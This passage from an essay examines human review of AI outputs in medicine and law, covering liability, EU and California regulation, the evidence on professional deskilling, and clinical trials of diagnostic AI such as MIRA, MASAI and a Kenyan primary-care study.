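Defenders of review can also say that most of the studies tested it under poor conditions. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed all 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as feedback on how their decisions turned out. Without such feedback, a doctor can't learn which drafts to distrust. The studies that provided it had better results, though the evidence is tentative.

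Explanations are less dependable. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, but explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing, as CORA's citations did. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which showing clinicians visual explanations didn't undo the damage from biased AI advice.

Dividing up the work looks more promising. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, though they can't tell whether the division caused the improvement. A clinic could apply the idea by having the doctor read only the drafts that the system marks as doubtful. Suppose it marks 200 of its 1,000 drafts, and these include 40 of the 50 errors. If the doctor still catches 60% of the errors she reads and spoils 2% of the good drafts, she leaves about 29 errors instead of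 39. Even her hurried colleague would leave about 41, which is now fewer than the 50 left without review. Both would also have five times as long for each draft, so they would probably do better than this.

The drawback is that nobody reviews the other 800 cases. The AI substitutes for the doctor in those cases, and the 10 errors among them reach patients uncorrected. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the errors are and whether a patient who is unhappy with the answer can quickly reach a doctor.

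Clinics can also measure their reviewers' catch rate by planting errors. Airport security software similarly tests screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If doctors catch 30% of the planted errors, the clinic has to slow the queue, change the screen or stop claiming that a doctor checks everything. The test costs little, so an organisation that refuses to run it may be avoiding the result.

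### What a signature means in law

In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" around clinical AI, but stresses that this doesn't mean no law applies. A lot of law already applies to the person who signs.

In a malpractice case, the court asks whether the doctor took the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have taken in her position. She can't defend herself by saying that software wrote the reply about ibuprofen if a competent doctor would have checked the man's medication. But she isn't negligent for missing an AI error that no reasonable doctor would have noticed.

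This standard can discourage independent judgement. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that doctors are safest from liability when they follow standard care, so the law encourages them to use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway. Fear of liability can also give radiologists a reason to go along with an AI flag they doubt. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), members of the public acting as jurors were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed than if the radiologist had worked without AI.

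Lawyers and doctors also have a duty to supervise people who work under them. A consultant who lets a trainee operate unprepared is herself negligent. The hospital that employs the trainee is generally liable for his negligence too, even if the hospital did nothing wrong. Software isn't an employee, so the hospital probably isn't automatically liable for its errors. A patient would have to show that the doctor was careless in relying on the software, that the hospital was careless in choosing or monitoring it, or that the product was defective.

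### Invented citations

Courts have applied the duty to check most visibly to lawyers who file AI-written briefs. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research, and it supplied six court decisions that didn't exist. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading them. Under the federal rules, a lawyer who presents a document to the court certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. The judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000, but noted that using a reliable AI tool is not inherently improper.

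More than a thousand such cases have followed around the world, according to a database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, and penalties have risen. In 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated, and said that lawyers must personally read every citation they file. It also refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't told the court about the fake citations. The same year, a judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case, including a senior partner who had put his name to a colleague's work without checking the citations.

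These errors are easy to detect, since anyone can look up a case and see whether it exists. Lawyers also know that the duty to check is clear and the penalty is public. Yet they keep signing without checking, which is fairly strong evidence that a signature requirement doesn't make people check. The signature does settle who has to explain the errors afterwards, and the court can question that person. In October 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, admitted that staff had used AI to help prepare error-filled orders that went out under the judges' names. This is close to Blass's example of a judge who stops reading her clerk's drafts.

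### Laws that require a human

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The manufacturer of a defective AI system must compensate people for death, injury, property damage or data loss that the defect causes, even if the manufacturer took every care. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the claimant shows that it is likely.

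A third party's carelessness also doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If defective software suggests the ibuprofen and the doctor negligently approves it, the man can claim in full from the manufacturer, which may then pursue the doctor for her share. This makes the doctor less useful as a crumple zone, at least financially. But a wrong answer isn't always a defect, because the test is whether the product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and courts haven't yet said what that means for a system known to be wrong 5% of the time. The directive also doesn't help someone who has lost only a job or a benefit.

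Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply when the person explicitly consents, when a contract requires such a decision, or when a specific law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

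It is hard to say whether a decision is "solely" automated when a bank employee clicks "approve" on whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities say in their guidance that a "token gesture" isn't enough, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score, so having a human at the bank doesn't necessarily take the process outside the rule.

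The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. It requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it lists automation bias among the things those people must be able to watch for. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements nearly match what the doctor needs at each step, but they don't specify an amount of time. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

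In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. The ban raises the same problem as Article 22, since a manager who skims a ranking and signs the letters has arguably made a decision. An earlier bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025, tried to address this by requiring employers who relied mainly on software to have a person also review other evidence, such as personnel files and supervisors' evaluations. That rule would have been better than simply requiring a human decision, because an employee can more easily check whether someone opened her file than whether they thought about her case.

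### The doctors' position

The American Medical Association, the main professional body for American doctors, adopted principles on AI at its 2026 annual meeting. Under these principles, AI is an assistive tool and never an autonomous decision-maker, and physicians oversee any use of it in patient care, according to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. The association's separate 2026 report, *AI and the Practice of Medicine*, discusses physicians' responsibility and accountability for that care.

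An organisation of doctors has an interest in concluding that medicine needs doctors. Universal oversight will also sometimes require physicians to review work they are more likely to make worse than improve. The policy makes more sense as a claim about who decides and answers for the decision than as a claim about accuracy, but then physicians need enough time to make decisions they can answer for.

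Doctors seem aware of how exposed this leaves them. In a 2026 survey by the American Medical Association, 81% reported using AI or being aware of its use in their practice, and clear liability rules for errors were among their top regulatory priorities. Most (85%) wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice or to be responsible for the decision. This is a sensible request from people who may have to review the AI's work, since the choice of system largely determines how many errors they will need to catch.

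A framework from the American Medical Association adds that the profession must preserve the independent clinical expertise physicians need to exercise judgement and provide oversight. The doctor can spot the blood thinner because she has answered hundreds of such questions herself. Her successor may lack that experience if the job has only involved approving answers.

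## The professional's own agency and skill

A patient who gets a good answer about ibuprofen can't tell how much thought went into it. Much of a professional's judgement isn't visible in the finished work, so comparing finished work can't show whether that judgement has been lost.

### What a finished product doesn't show

Professionals often begin by changing the question they are asked. A head teacher asks an educational psychologist how to get a disruptive nine-year-old to follow instructions. The psychologist has the boy's hearing tested first and finds that he can't hear the instructions. A behaviour plan would have answered the head teacher's question but would not have helped the boy.

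Professionals choose which considerations count. An auditor finds a £20,000 error in the accounts of a company with sales of many millions. She could ignore it based on size alone, but correcting it would turn the year's small profit into a loss and cost the directors their bonuses, so she treats it as serious. People who read the accounts later see the corrected figure but not her reasons for correcting it.

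Good judgement sometimes means breaking a rule. For example, a ward sister might let a dying man's dog visit him although the hospital bans animals, because she thinks the visit matters more to him than the small risk of infection. She accepts that she may get into trouble for it.

A refusal may leave no product. An engineer who won't certify a balcony because the owner won't let her inspect the supports has nothing to hand over. A test like GDPval, which ranks finished documents, has no obvious way to credit her refusal.

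A professional commits to standing by the result. A solicitor who tells a couple that their will is sound expects to defend it if a relative challenges it. A website might produce an identical will, but nobody there has promised to defend it.

Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, gives a similar list and argues that it would apply even if an AI system carried out every specified task flawlessly. People would still have to set the system's goals, give reasons for relying on its results, challenge those results, and refuse or redesign the arrangement when it does harm. They would also need to take part in the shared work through which people learn to judge.

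Today's AI systems can do some of this. If the head teacher described the boy to one, it might well suggest a hearing test. Yao's argument is about authority rather than ability, since the imagined system has no right to decide which purposes should govern. But Yao stipulates this, so the argument won't persuade anyone willing to give a machine that right. It still shows that a school or hospital has decisions to make after buying excellent outputs.

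### Control without judgement

A person can have the final say over every decision and still leave the important question to someone else, or to nobody. Walton (2026), an independent author who founded a company that builds AI systems, gives an example in the preprint *The Decision No One Authored*. An employer trains an AI system on its old hiring records to predict which applicants will be "high performers". The system ranks the applicants, and a hiring manager decides whom to interview. She can always overrule the ranking, and the employer can later identify who made each decision.

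But she has never examined what "high performer" means. Perhaps past managers gave their best ratings to people who stayed late, so the ranking favours applicants who resemble those employees. When she rejects two of the top ten because their cover letters are careless, she feels that she is using her judgement, but she is choosing among applicants already selected by a standard she hasn't examined.

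Walton calls the missing element authorship, which means exercising judgement over the standards that determine a decision. People can fail to exercise it when they decide what the system is for, what its output must achieve, whether the output is right, whether to act on it, and what final form to approve.

The more reliable a system is, the more tempting it is to stop questioning its output. If a ranking of job candidates has produced good hires for three years, checking it can seem unnecessary. Walton compares this with what the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. A component repeatedly performed outside its tested limits and came back intact, and people took each safe return as evidence that they could exceed those limits.

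The standard shouldn't be too demanding, though. No manager works out from scratch what her company should value, and personnel departments handed out scoring sheets long before AI. But when an AI learns its criteria from old records, there may be nobody who can defend them, as with the surgeon's program. It seems enough for the manager to know who can change the criteria and to recognise when they would lead to the wrong decision about an applicant, such as one who took five years off to care for a parent.

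### Good for the client or good for the professional

The manager's judgement may matter because it can lead to better hires. If that is the only reason, her agency stops mattering if the system hires better without her. Exercising judgement may also be valuable in itself, as part of directing her own work, achieving something and finding the work meaningful.

In *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021), Danaher and Nyholm focus on achievement. Roughly, a person achieves something when she produces a worthwhile result through her own effort and skill. A radiologist who finds a faint tumour after a careful search has achieved something. If software finds it and she clicks "confirm", the patient is just as well off, but the radiologist has much less to be proud of. Danaher and Nyholm call this an achievement gap and describe it as the reverse of a responsibility gap, because there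 is a good result but nobody deserves the credit for it.

Professions exist for their clients, so the client's interest should win when something serious is at stake. A patient with a tumour has no duty to give his radiologist a sense of achievement, and a radiologist who left better software switched off because she enjoyed the search would be behaving disgracefully. But the professional's interest can still count for something. We think hospitals should give nurses reasonable hours partly for the nurses' own sake, and a hospital choosing between two equally accurate systems could pick the one that leaves its doctors more of the interesting work.

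Another reply is that delegation can free people to exercise agency elsewhere. *Ontological deskilling*, an article about expertise in precision medicine, reports the common hope that AI will take over repetitive tasks and give doctors more time for complex reasoning and patients. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* argues for using AI to augment doctors, but acknowledges that overreliance could keep early-career doctors from acquiring essential skills.

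The hope is reasonable, since few doctors went into medicine to fill in billing forms. But someone has to decide what happens to the time that AI saves. A clinic can use it to give a doctor longer appointments or more of them. At the software company that tripled its output, reviewers got twice as many changes to review. Many people also learn what a normal case looks like by handling routine ones, so if those are delegated to AI, a junior doctor may not be ready for the complex reasoning left to her.

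### From less practice to fewer successors

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task after a machine has taken it over. It would make agency matter even to someone who cares only about clients. Doctors who delegate a task could practice it less and be corrected less often as their work shifts from doing the task to supervising it. They would then perform worse when the system is off or fails. They would also catch fewer of the system's errors, because checking work takes many of the same skills as doing it. Eventually, the experts would have less to teach, and the juniors would have fewer cases to learn from.

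The last step is probably the hardest to reverse, because someone who never learned a skill cannot recover it through practice, as an out-of-practice expert can. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling".

Each step is plausible, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Most of the direct evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Hospitals measure a doctor's performance by adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

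### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) retrospectively compares colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it at the end of 2021. The comparison covers 795 examinations from the three months before the change and 648 from the three months after, when the date of an examination determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

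Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

However, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The study counted 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The new patients may have differed in ways the records didn't capture, since the reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of them. The study also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised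 against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from the 28.4% they had managed without it a few months earlier, although this difference could be due to chance. If AI helps, the drop could mean that the later patients had fewer adenomas, or that the doctors had got worse and the AI only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. They add that if it is right, earlier trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in their comparison groups had become used to having help.

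The fall was also uneven, with about two-thirds of the missing detections due to the five women among the doctors, whose detection rate dropped from an unusually high 37.5% to 22.4%. Doctors who have an exceptionally good few months tend to do less well in the next few, whatever equipment they use. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

Three months is a very short time for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to drift in that time for other reasons, but this counts just as much against the idea that AI eroded them. Their suggestion that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI fits the timing better. Either problem could lead a doctor to miss an adenoma, but a change in attention is probably easier to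 reverse than a lost skill.

### Later studies

Two later publications found no decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. The study used a slightly different measure, the share of examinations that found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

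For the six experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, that final share was no better than their share before AI, so they seem to have neither learned from the AI nor lost skill by using it.

The Norwegian result contradicts the Polish one less than it seems to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether when researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian results are also compatible with a fall of around five points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. AI hadn't improved those doctors'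 detection, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, is closer in design to the Polish one because doctors worked with and without AI during the same period. One hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the 53 doctors didn't get worse without AI, and that those who already had high detection rates kept improving. But doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide some harm from AI.

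*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. That study is still a good reason to run better trials, but not to tell patients that AI has made their doctors worse.

### Learning with an assistant

The evidence about people who are still learning is stronger and more worrying. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the experiments, including one by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those without it, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Students given a version that offered hints instead of solutions scored even higher in practice and did about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

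Shen and Tamkin's experiment is closer to professional work. Software engineers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library scored 17% lower on a quiz about it, and the AI didn't save them a significant amount of time.

But using AI can also improve how people perform without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had studied with AI did better on a test without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. There was still a gain after excluding students who broke the test rules. According to Fan, students who asked the assistant to explain concepts benefited most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it.

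*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern. In the better controlled of two experiments with fractions, people worked through 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then attempted three more unaided. Those who had used AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others. Among the AI users, those who had mostly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%.

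This experiment probably measured effort more than skill, because people don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes and participants lost nothing by giving up. Participants also chose whether to ask for hints or answers. As Fan points out, better or more motivated learners may prefer explanations, so asking for explanations may not be what helped them. Still, people probably learn a skill better when they practise it.

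Less is known about whether weaker skill leads to weaker checking. The mammogram experiment offers some indirect evidence, since wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists far more often than the most experienced. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) suggests that people can also lose track of work they have just handed in. Researchers asked programming students to recall any line of the code they had just submitted. Of those who had worked without AI, 85% could do so accurately, compared with 48% of those who had used it. In a later test, 41% of the AI users couldn't recall a single line, compared with 4% of the others. The students without AI had spent nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

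Fan cites early studies in which firms that adopt AI hire fewer junior staff, and economic models in which automating entry-level tasks removes the work through which juniors learn tacit skills. These firms may be hiring fewer juniors for other reasons. It will take years to find out whether they run short of experts, and if they do, they won't be able to train replacements quickly.

### Moral skill

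The philosopher Shannon Vallor extended the idea of deskilling to ethics in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). She argues that good character depends on moral skills, such as noticing what matters in a situation and responding well, and that people acquire these, like technical skills, through repeated practice. A machine that takes away opportunities for practice may therefore leave people worse at making moral choices. Her examples include autonomous weapons and robots that care for the sick or elderly. She also thinks technology could improve moral skills if people design and use it for that purpose.

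A young doctor who has to tell a family that further treatment won't help will probably do it clumsily at first. If software writes the words for her, the first families may well hear something better, but she may never learn to notice when a daughter has understood and a father hasn't. Hardly anyone has tested whether this happens, partly because there is no measure of tact or courage comparable to the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy. For the same reason, a hospital could lose these skills without any change in its figures.

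Some skills can be lost without harm. Yao notes that most people no longer use logarithm tables and are no worse off. Before dropping a task, we should ask what else people learned by doing it. For example, a doctor who no longer calculates risk scores by hand still has to notice when a score makes no sense for her patient.

### Keeping people able to do the work

One proposed remedy is to handle some cases without automation. The transplant society recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. In *How technology can impede judgement* (2026), published by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, the consultant Craig Stirk suggests withholding automation on selected engagements so that juniors learn to spot patterns themselves, but he offers no data.

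The colonoscopy studies give little support to the idea that regular practice without AI protects doctors' skills. The Polish centres left the AI off for nearly half of their examinations in the later period, and detection fell in those examinations. If that result is real, the practice didn't protect the doctors. The Japanese doctors also worked without AI much of the time and kept their skills, but nobody knows whether they would have lost them otherwise.

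Patients may also be worse off when doctors practise without AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a sizeable polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 with AI than before they had it, so the patients of the doctors who most need practice benefit most from the software. Trainees could avoid this conflict by practising on recorded cases, or by searching unaided and then switching on the AI for a second look.

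That second look is a version of another remedy, forming a view before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call such techniques cognitive forcing. In a 2021 online experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people accepted wrong AI suggestions less often with cognitive forcing than with ordinary explanations, but liked the most effective designs least. People can still defer to a wrong AI, as some physicians did when they gave up correct answers after seeing CORA's. A more certain benefit is that people keep doing the task and can compare their answer with the AI's each time. A hurried reviewer can defeat the technique by entering the first guess that comes to mind.

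Training can also test whether people can defend delegated work. Yao proposes that schools and other institutions assess a person's "accountable relation" to work done with AI, instead of treating the polished product as proof of understanding. The hiring manager's employer could give her a ranking with a strong candidate deliberately placed near the bottom, and ask her why the system put him there, whether she agrees, and what would change her mind. This would test whether she understands the criteria, which her past hiring record doesn't show.

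A test without AI measures whether a professional could do the job alone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise competitive programming. Among ordinary users, those whose practice patterns suggested reliance on AI improved more slowly. This was not true among users linked to the teams of two elite contests. One explanation is that these contests prohibit AI, so people who let it replace their practice fail to qualify. The data are correlational, so stronger programmers may also just use AI better.

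Professionals probably need to be tested both on doing the job alone and on defending their work. Someone who can do the job alone may still approve an AI's ranking without reading it, and a fluent speaker can learn to defend work she couldn't have done or corrected. An employer has little incentive to pay for either test, or for the slower work that practice requires, because competitors can hire the people that employer has trained. A licensing body could require every employer to provide both the tests and the practice.

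## Diagnosis and the choice of treatment

Researchers have probably tested AI more carefully in medicine than in any other profession, but their studies look at different parts of a patient's care. For example, a 68-year-old man's routine blood test might show a high level of PSA, a protein from the prostate. This finding means only that something may be wrong. A scan and a biopsy then lead to a diagnosis of a small cancer that hasn't spread. Next he has to choose a treatment. Surgery could leave him incontinent or impotent, while monitoring the cancer could give it time to spread. The outcome is the length and quality of his life afterwards.

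A system that improves one of these steps may not improve the next. It could find more cancers without helping anyone live longer, or diagnose a patient correctly but recommend a treatment he will regret.

The physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino thought a doctor has to work out what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. In *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue that technology can help with the first two, but that the last takes practical wisdom about a particular person. They also think a doctor fails her patients if she refuses, without a good reason, to use a tool that demonstrably reduces errors in some task.

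### MIRA's simulated emergency department

In *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026) tested MIRA, an AI system they built, on the records of real patients from a Boston hospital. A second AI system played each patient, answering questions only from the history in that patient's notes. MIRA could question the patient, order tests, read the results, make a diagnosis, prescribe drugs and book an operation, choosing from more than 85,000 options. Doctors worked through some of the same cases with the same simulated patient and the same options.

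MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases, each involving one of eight conditions such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer. On the same cases, four board-certified physicians got 78.1% right, about 30 fewer than MIRA, and a group of six doctors, four of them still in training, got 71.1%.

This is a large difference, but it is hard to apply to real emergency departments because of how the researchers chose the cases. They kept only patients whose diagnosis on arrival corresponded to the one on discharge, so the doctors who originally treated them had been broadly right from the start. The 78.1% measures how well doctors did in the simulation, and it doesn't mean that emergency doctors miss a fifth of such diagnoses. The selection also excluded patients whose first diagnosis was wrong, who might have gained most from a better system.

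The simulation was also awkward for people. Hospitals usually let a doctor order a standard panel of blood tests with one click, but here the doctors had to pick each test from a list of 246. They requested 28% of the blood tests that the hospital had originally run, while MIRA requested 51%. In the peer review file for *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), one referee objected that the task in an early draft was "optimized for an AI agent not a human". Another pointed out that doctors who sensibly wrote "continue home meds" had scored zero for medication, because the scoring rewarded only a full list of drugs. The published version answers some of the referees' criticisms, for instance by adding the four board-certified physicians and several safety checks.

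A physician who reviewed MIRA's prescriptions for 56 patients found no dangerous drug interactions, allergy mismatches or doses unsafe for the patient's kidneys. In a separate test on 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and blood clots in the lung, a modified version of MIRA admitted every patient who needed a hospital bed, but also 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

Newer systems might do even better, since MIRA runs on what The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* calls outdated base models. But Ferber and colleagues can't rule out that the hospital records were in those models' training data, which would inflate the score. They don't propose replacing doctors, and expect hospitals to start with narrow tasks that a physician reviews. MIRA's diagnoses could be marked right or wrong, but nobody took the drugs it prescribed, so the study can't show whether patients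 would have recovered sooner.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI with real patients on the earlier step of finding a disease. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard reading or to a group in which AI software sent each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas for them. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram.

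According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. False alarms didn't rise significantly.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't necessarily a benefit. A follow-up by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial required that AI-supported screening not raise the rate by more than 20%. The data are compatible with a change between a 35% fall and an 18% rise, so AI-supported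 screening met the requirement, but the trial doesn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

The follow-up also found that sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. We can roughly reproduce these figures from the two rates:

with AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5%

without AI: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If AI had found those and left interval cancers at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, even if every extra cancer had been harmless. The cancer organisation's experts think the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, since such cancers can take more than two years to cause symptoms. Later screening rounds should show whether women in the AI group have fewer advanced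 cancers.

MASAI is strong evidence for letting software determine how much attention a mammogram gets, while a radiologist still reads every image and can be asked about it. The trial doesn't show that a clinic could safely let the software clear mammograms by itself.

### Clinics in Kenya

Few studies have followed patients long enough to see whether they got better. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a Kenyan trial as one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes. In 16 clinics, clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma, who provide much of Kenya's primary care) wrote their notes on a computer. For half of them, a system called AI Consult checked the notes as they worked and raised a red alert when something looked wrong or harmful.

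One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if the tool hadn't prompted her. She instead referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the problem and started treatment. The notes also improved on average. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report that when experts reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI, as were the odds for the treatment plan.

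The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

Diagnoses could improve without patients noticing. About 98% of patients did well in both groups, which left little to improve. Most had fevers or infections, many of which clear up even after a poor diagnosis. The experts judged what clinicians had written down, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. Correct antibiotic use, one of the more direct measures of treatment, didn't change detectably.

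Clinicians also left much of the good advice unused, which matters because a more accurate system can benefit patients only if someone acts on what it gets right. Experts who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice fully in only about 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases.

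### Parsons and Rodman on owning the risk

In October 2026 two physicians, Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard, argued in a medical journal that doctors should welcome AI's growing accuracy but remain responsible for what happens next. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), they reason that choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a patient should accept. Guidelines rest on trials, and many patients differ from the people in those trials because they have several illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. Good doctors therefore often depart from the technically correct answer, and "someone must answer for that deviation". Parsons and Rodman think a doctor can answer for it only if she still reasons about the decision herself and has a stake in the outcome.

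Suppose the guideline for the man with prostate cancer favours surgery, but he looks after a wife with dementia and has to lift her several times a day. He and his doctor agree to monitor the cancer for a year while they find her a carer. If it spreads in that year, he should be able to ask the doctor why they waited, and her explanation should include his wife's need for care.

A test that scores treatments against guidelines would mark this decision wrong. MIRA followed guidelines more often than the board-certified physicians did, by an average of 35 percentage points. By Parsons and Rodman's argument, part of such a gap could reflect good judgement, though probably not much of it here, since many departures from guidelines are oversights. MIRA more often gave intravenous fluids to patients with pancreatitis, for example, and it's hard to think of a personal goal that would explain leaving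 them out.

Parsons and Rodman's claim about having a stake is weaker. A doctor who must answer for the result does weigh the options differently, as they say, but she may weigh them worse, because fear of liability can push her to go along with an AI flag she doubts. In an example from BMJ Future Health (2026), an endocrinologist thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst but has to justify skipping a biopsy because an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. Her stake makes her less willing to go against the AI, the opposite of what Parsons and Rodman want. Holding doctors to account helps patients most when the people judging them ask whether their reasons were good, not just who turned out to be right.

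Parsons and Rodman can accept that AI is getting better at choosing treatments, because their objection is that it can't take responsibility for the choice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists recommending treatments and managing chronic conditions among the tasks at which language models reportedly outperform physicians. A good system could also ask the man about his home life and suggest monitoring. A hospital could answer for the system's general record, but the man would still need a person who knew why his case was an exception and could change the plan when his wife moved into a care home.

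### What an answerable doctor is worth

Parsons and Rodman say that no degree of accuracy would let AI take over this role. A patient might disagree if he had to choose between a doctor who will answer for her decisions and a much more accurate system whose decisions nobody will answer for.

After a mistake, the doctor can see him again, notice that something is wrong, change the treatment and explain what happened. Suppose this removes some share of the harm that the mistake would otherwise do. If mistakes by the doctor and the system are equally serious to begin with, he is better off with the doctor when

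share of harm removed > 1 − (system's error rate ÷ doctor's error rate)

On the MIRA figures, the system errs in 12.2% of cases and the doctor in 21.9%, so having an answerable doctor would have to remove more than 44% of the harm from her errors. That would be difficult when an inflamed appendix may burst before the follow-up appointment. The share she has to remove depends on the ratio between the error rates, not the gap in percentage points. With a gap of five points, she has to remove only 17% of the harm if she errs in 30% of cases and the system in 25%, but 83% if she errs in 6% and the system in 1%.

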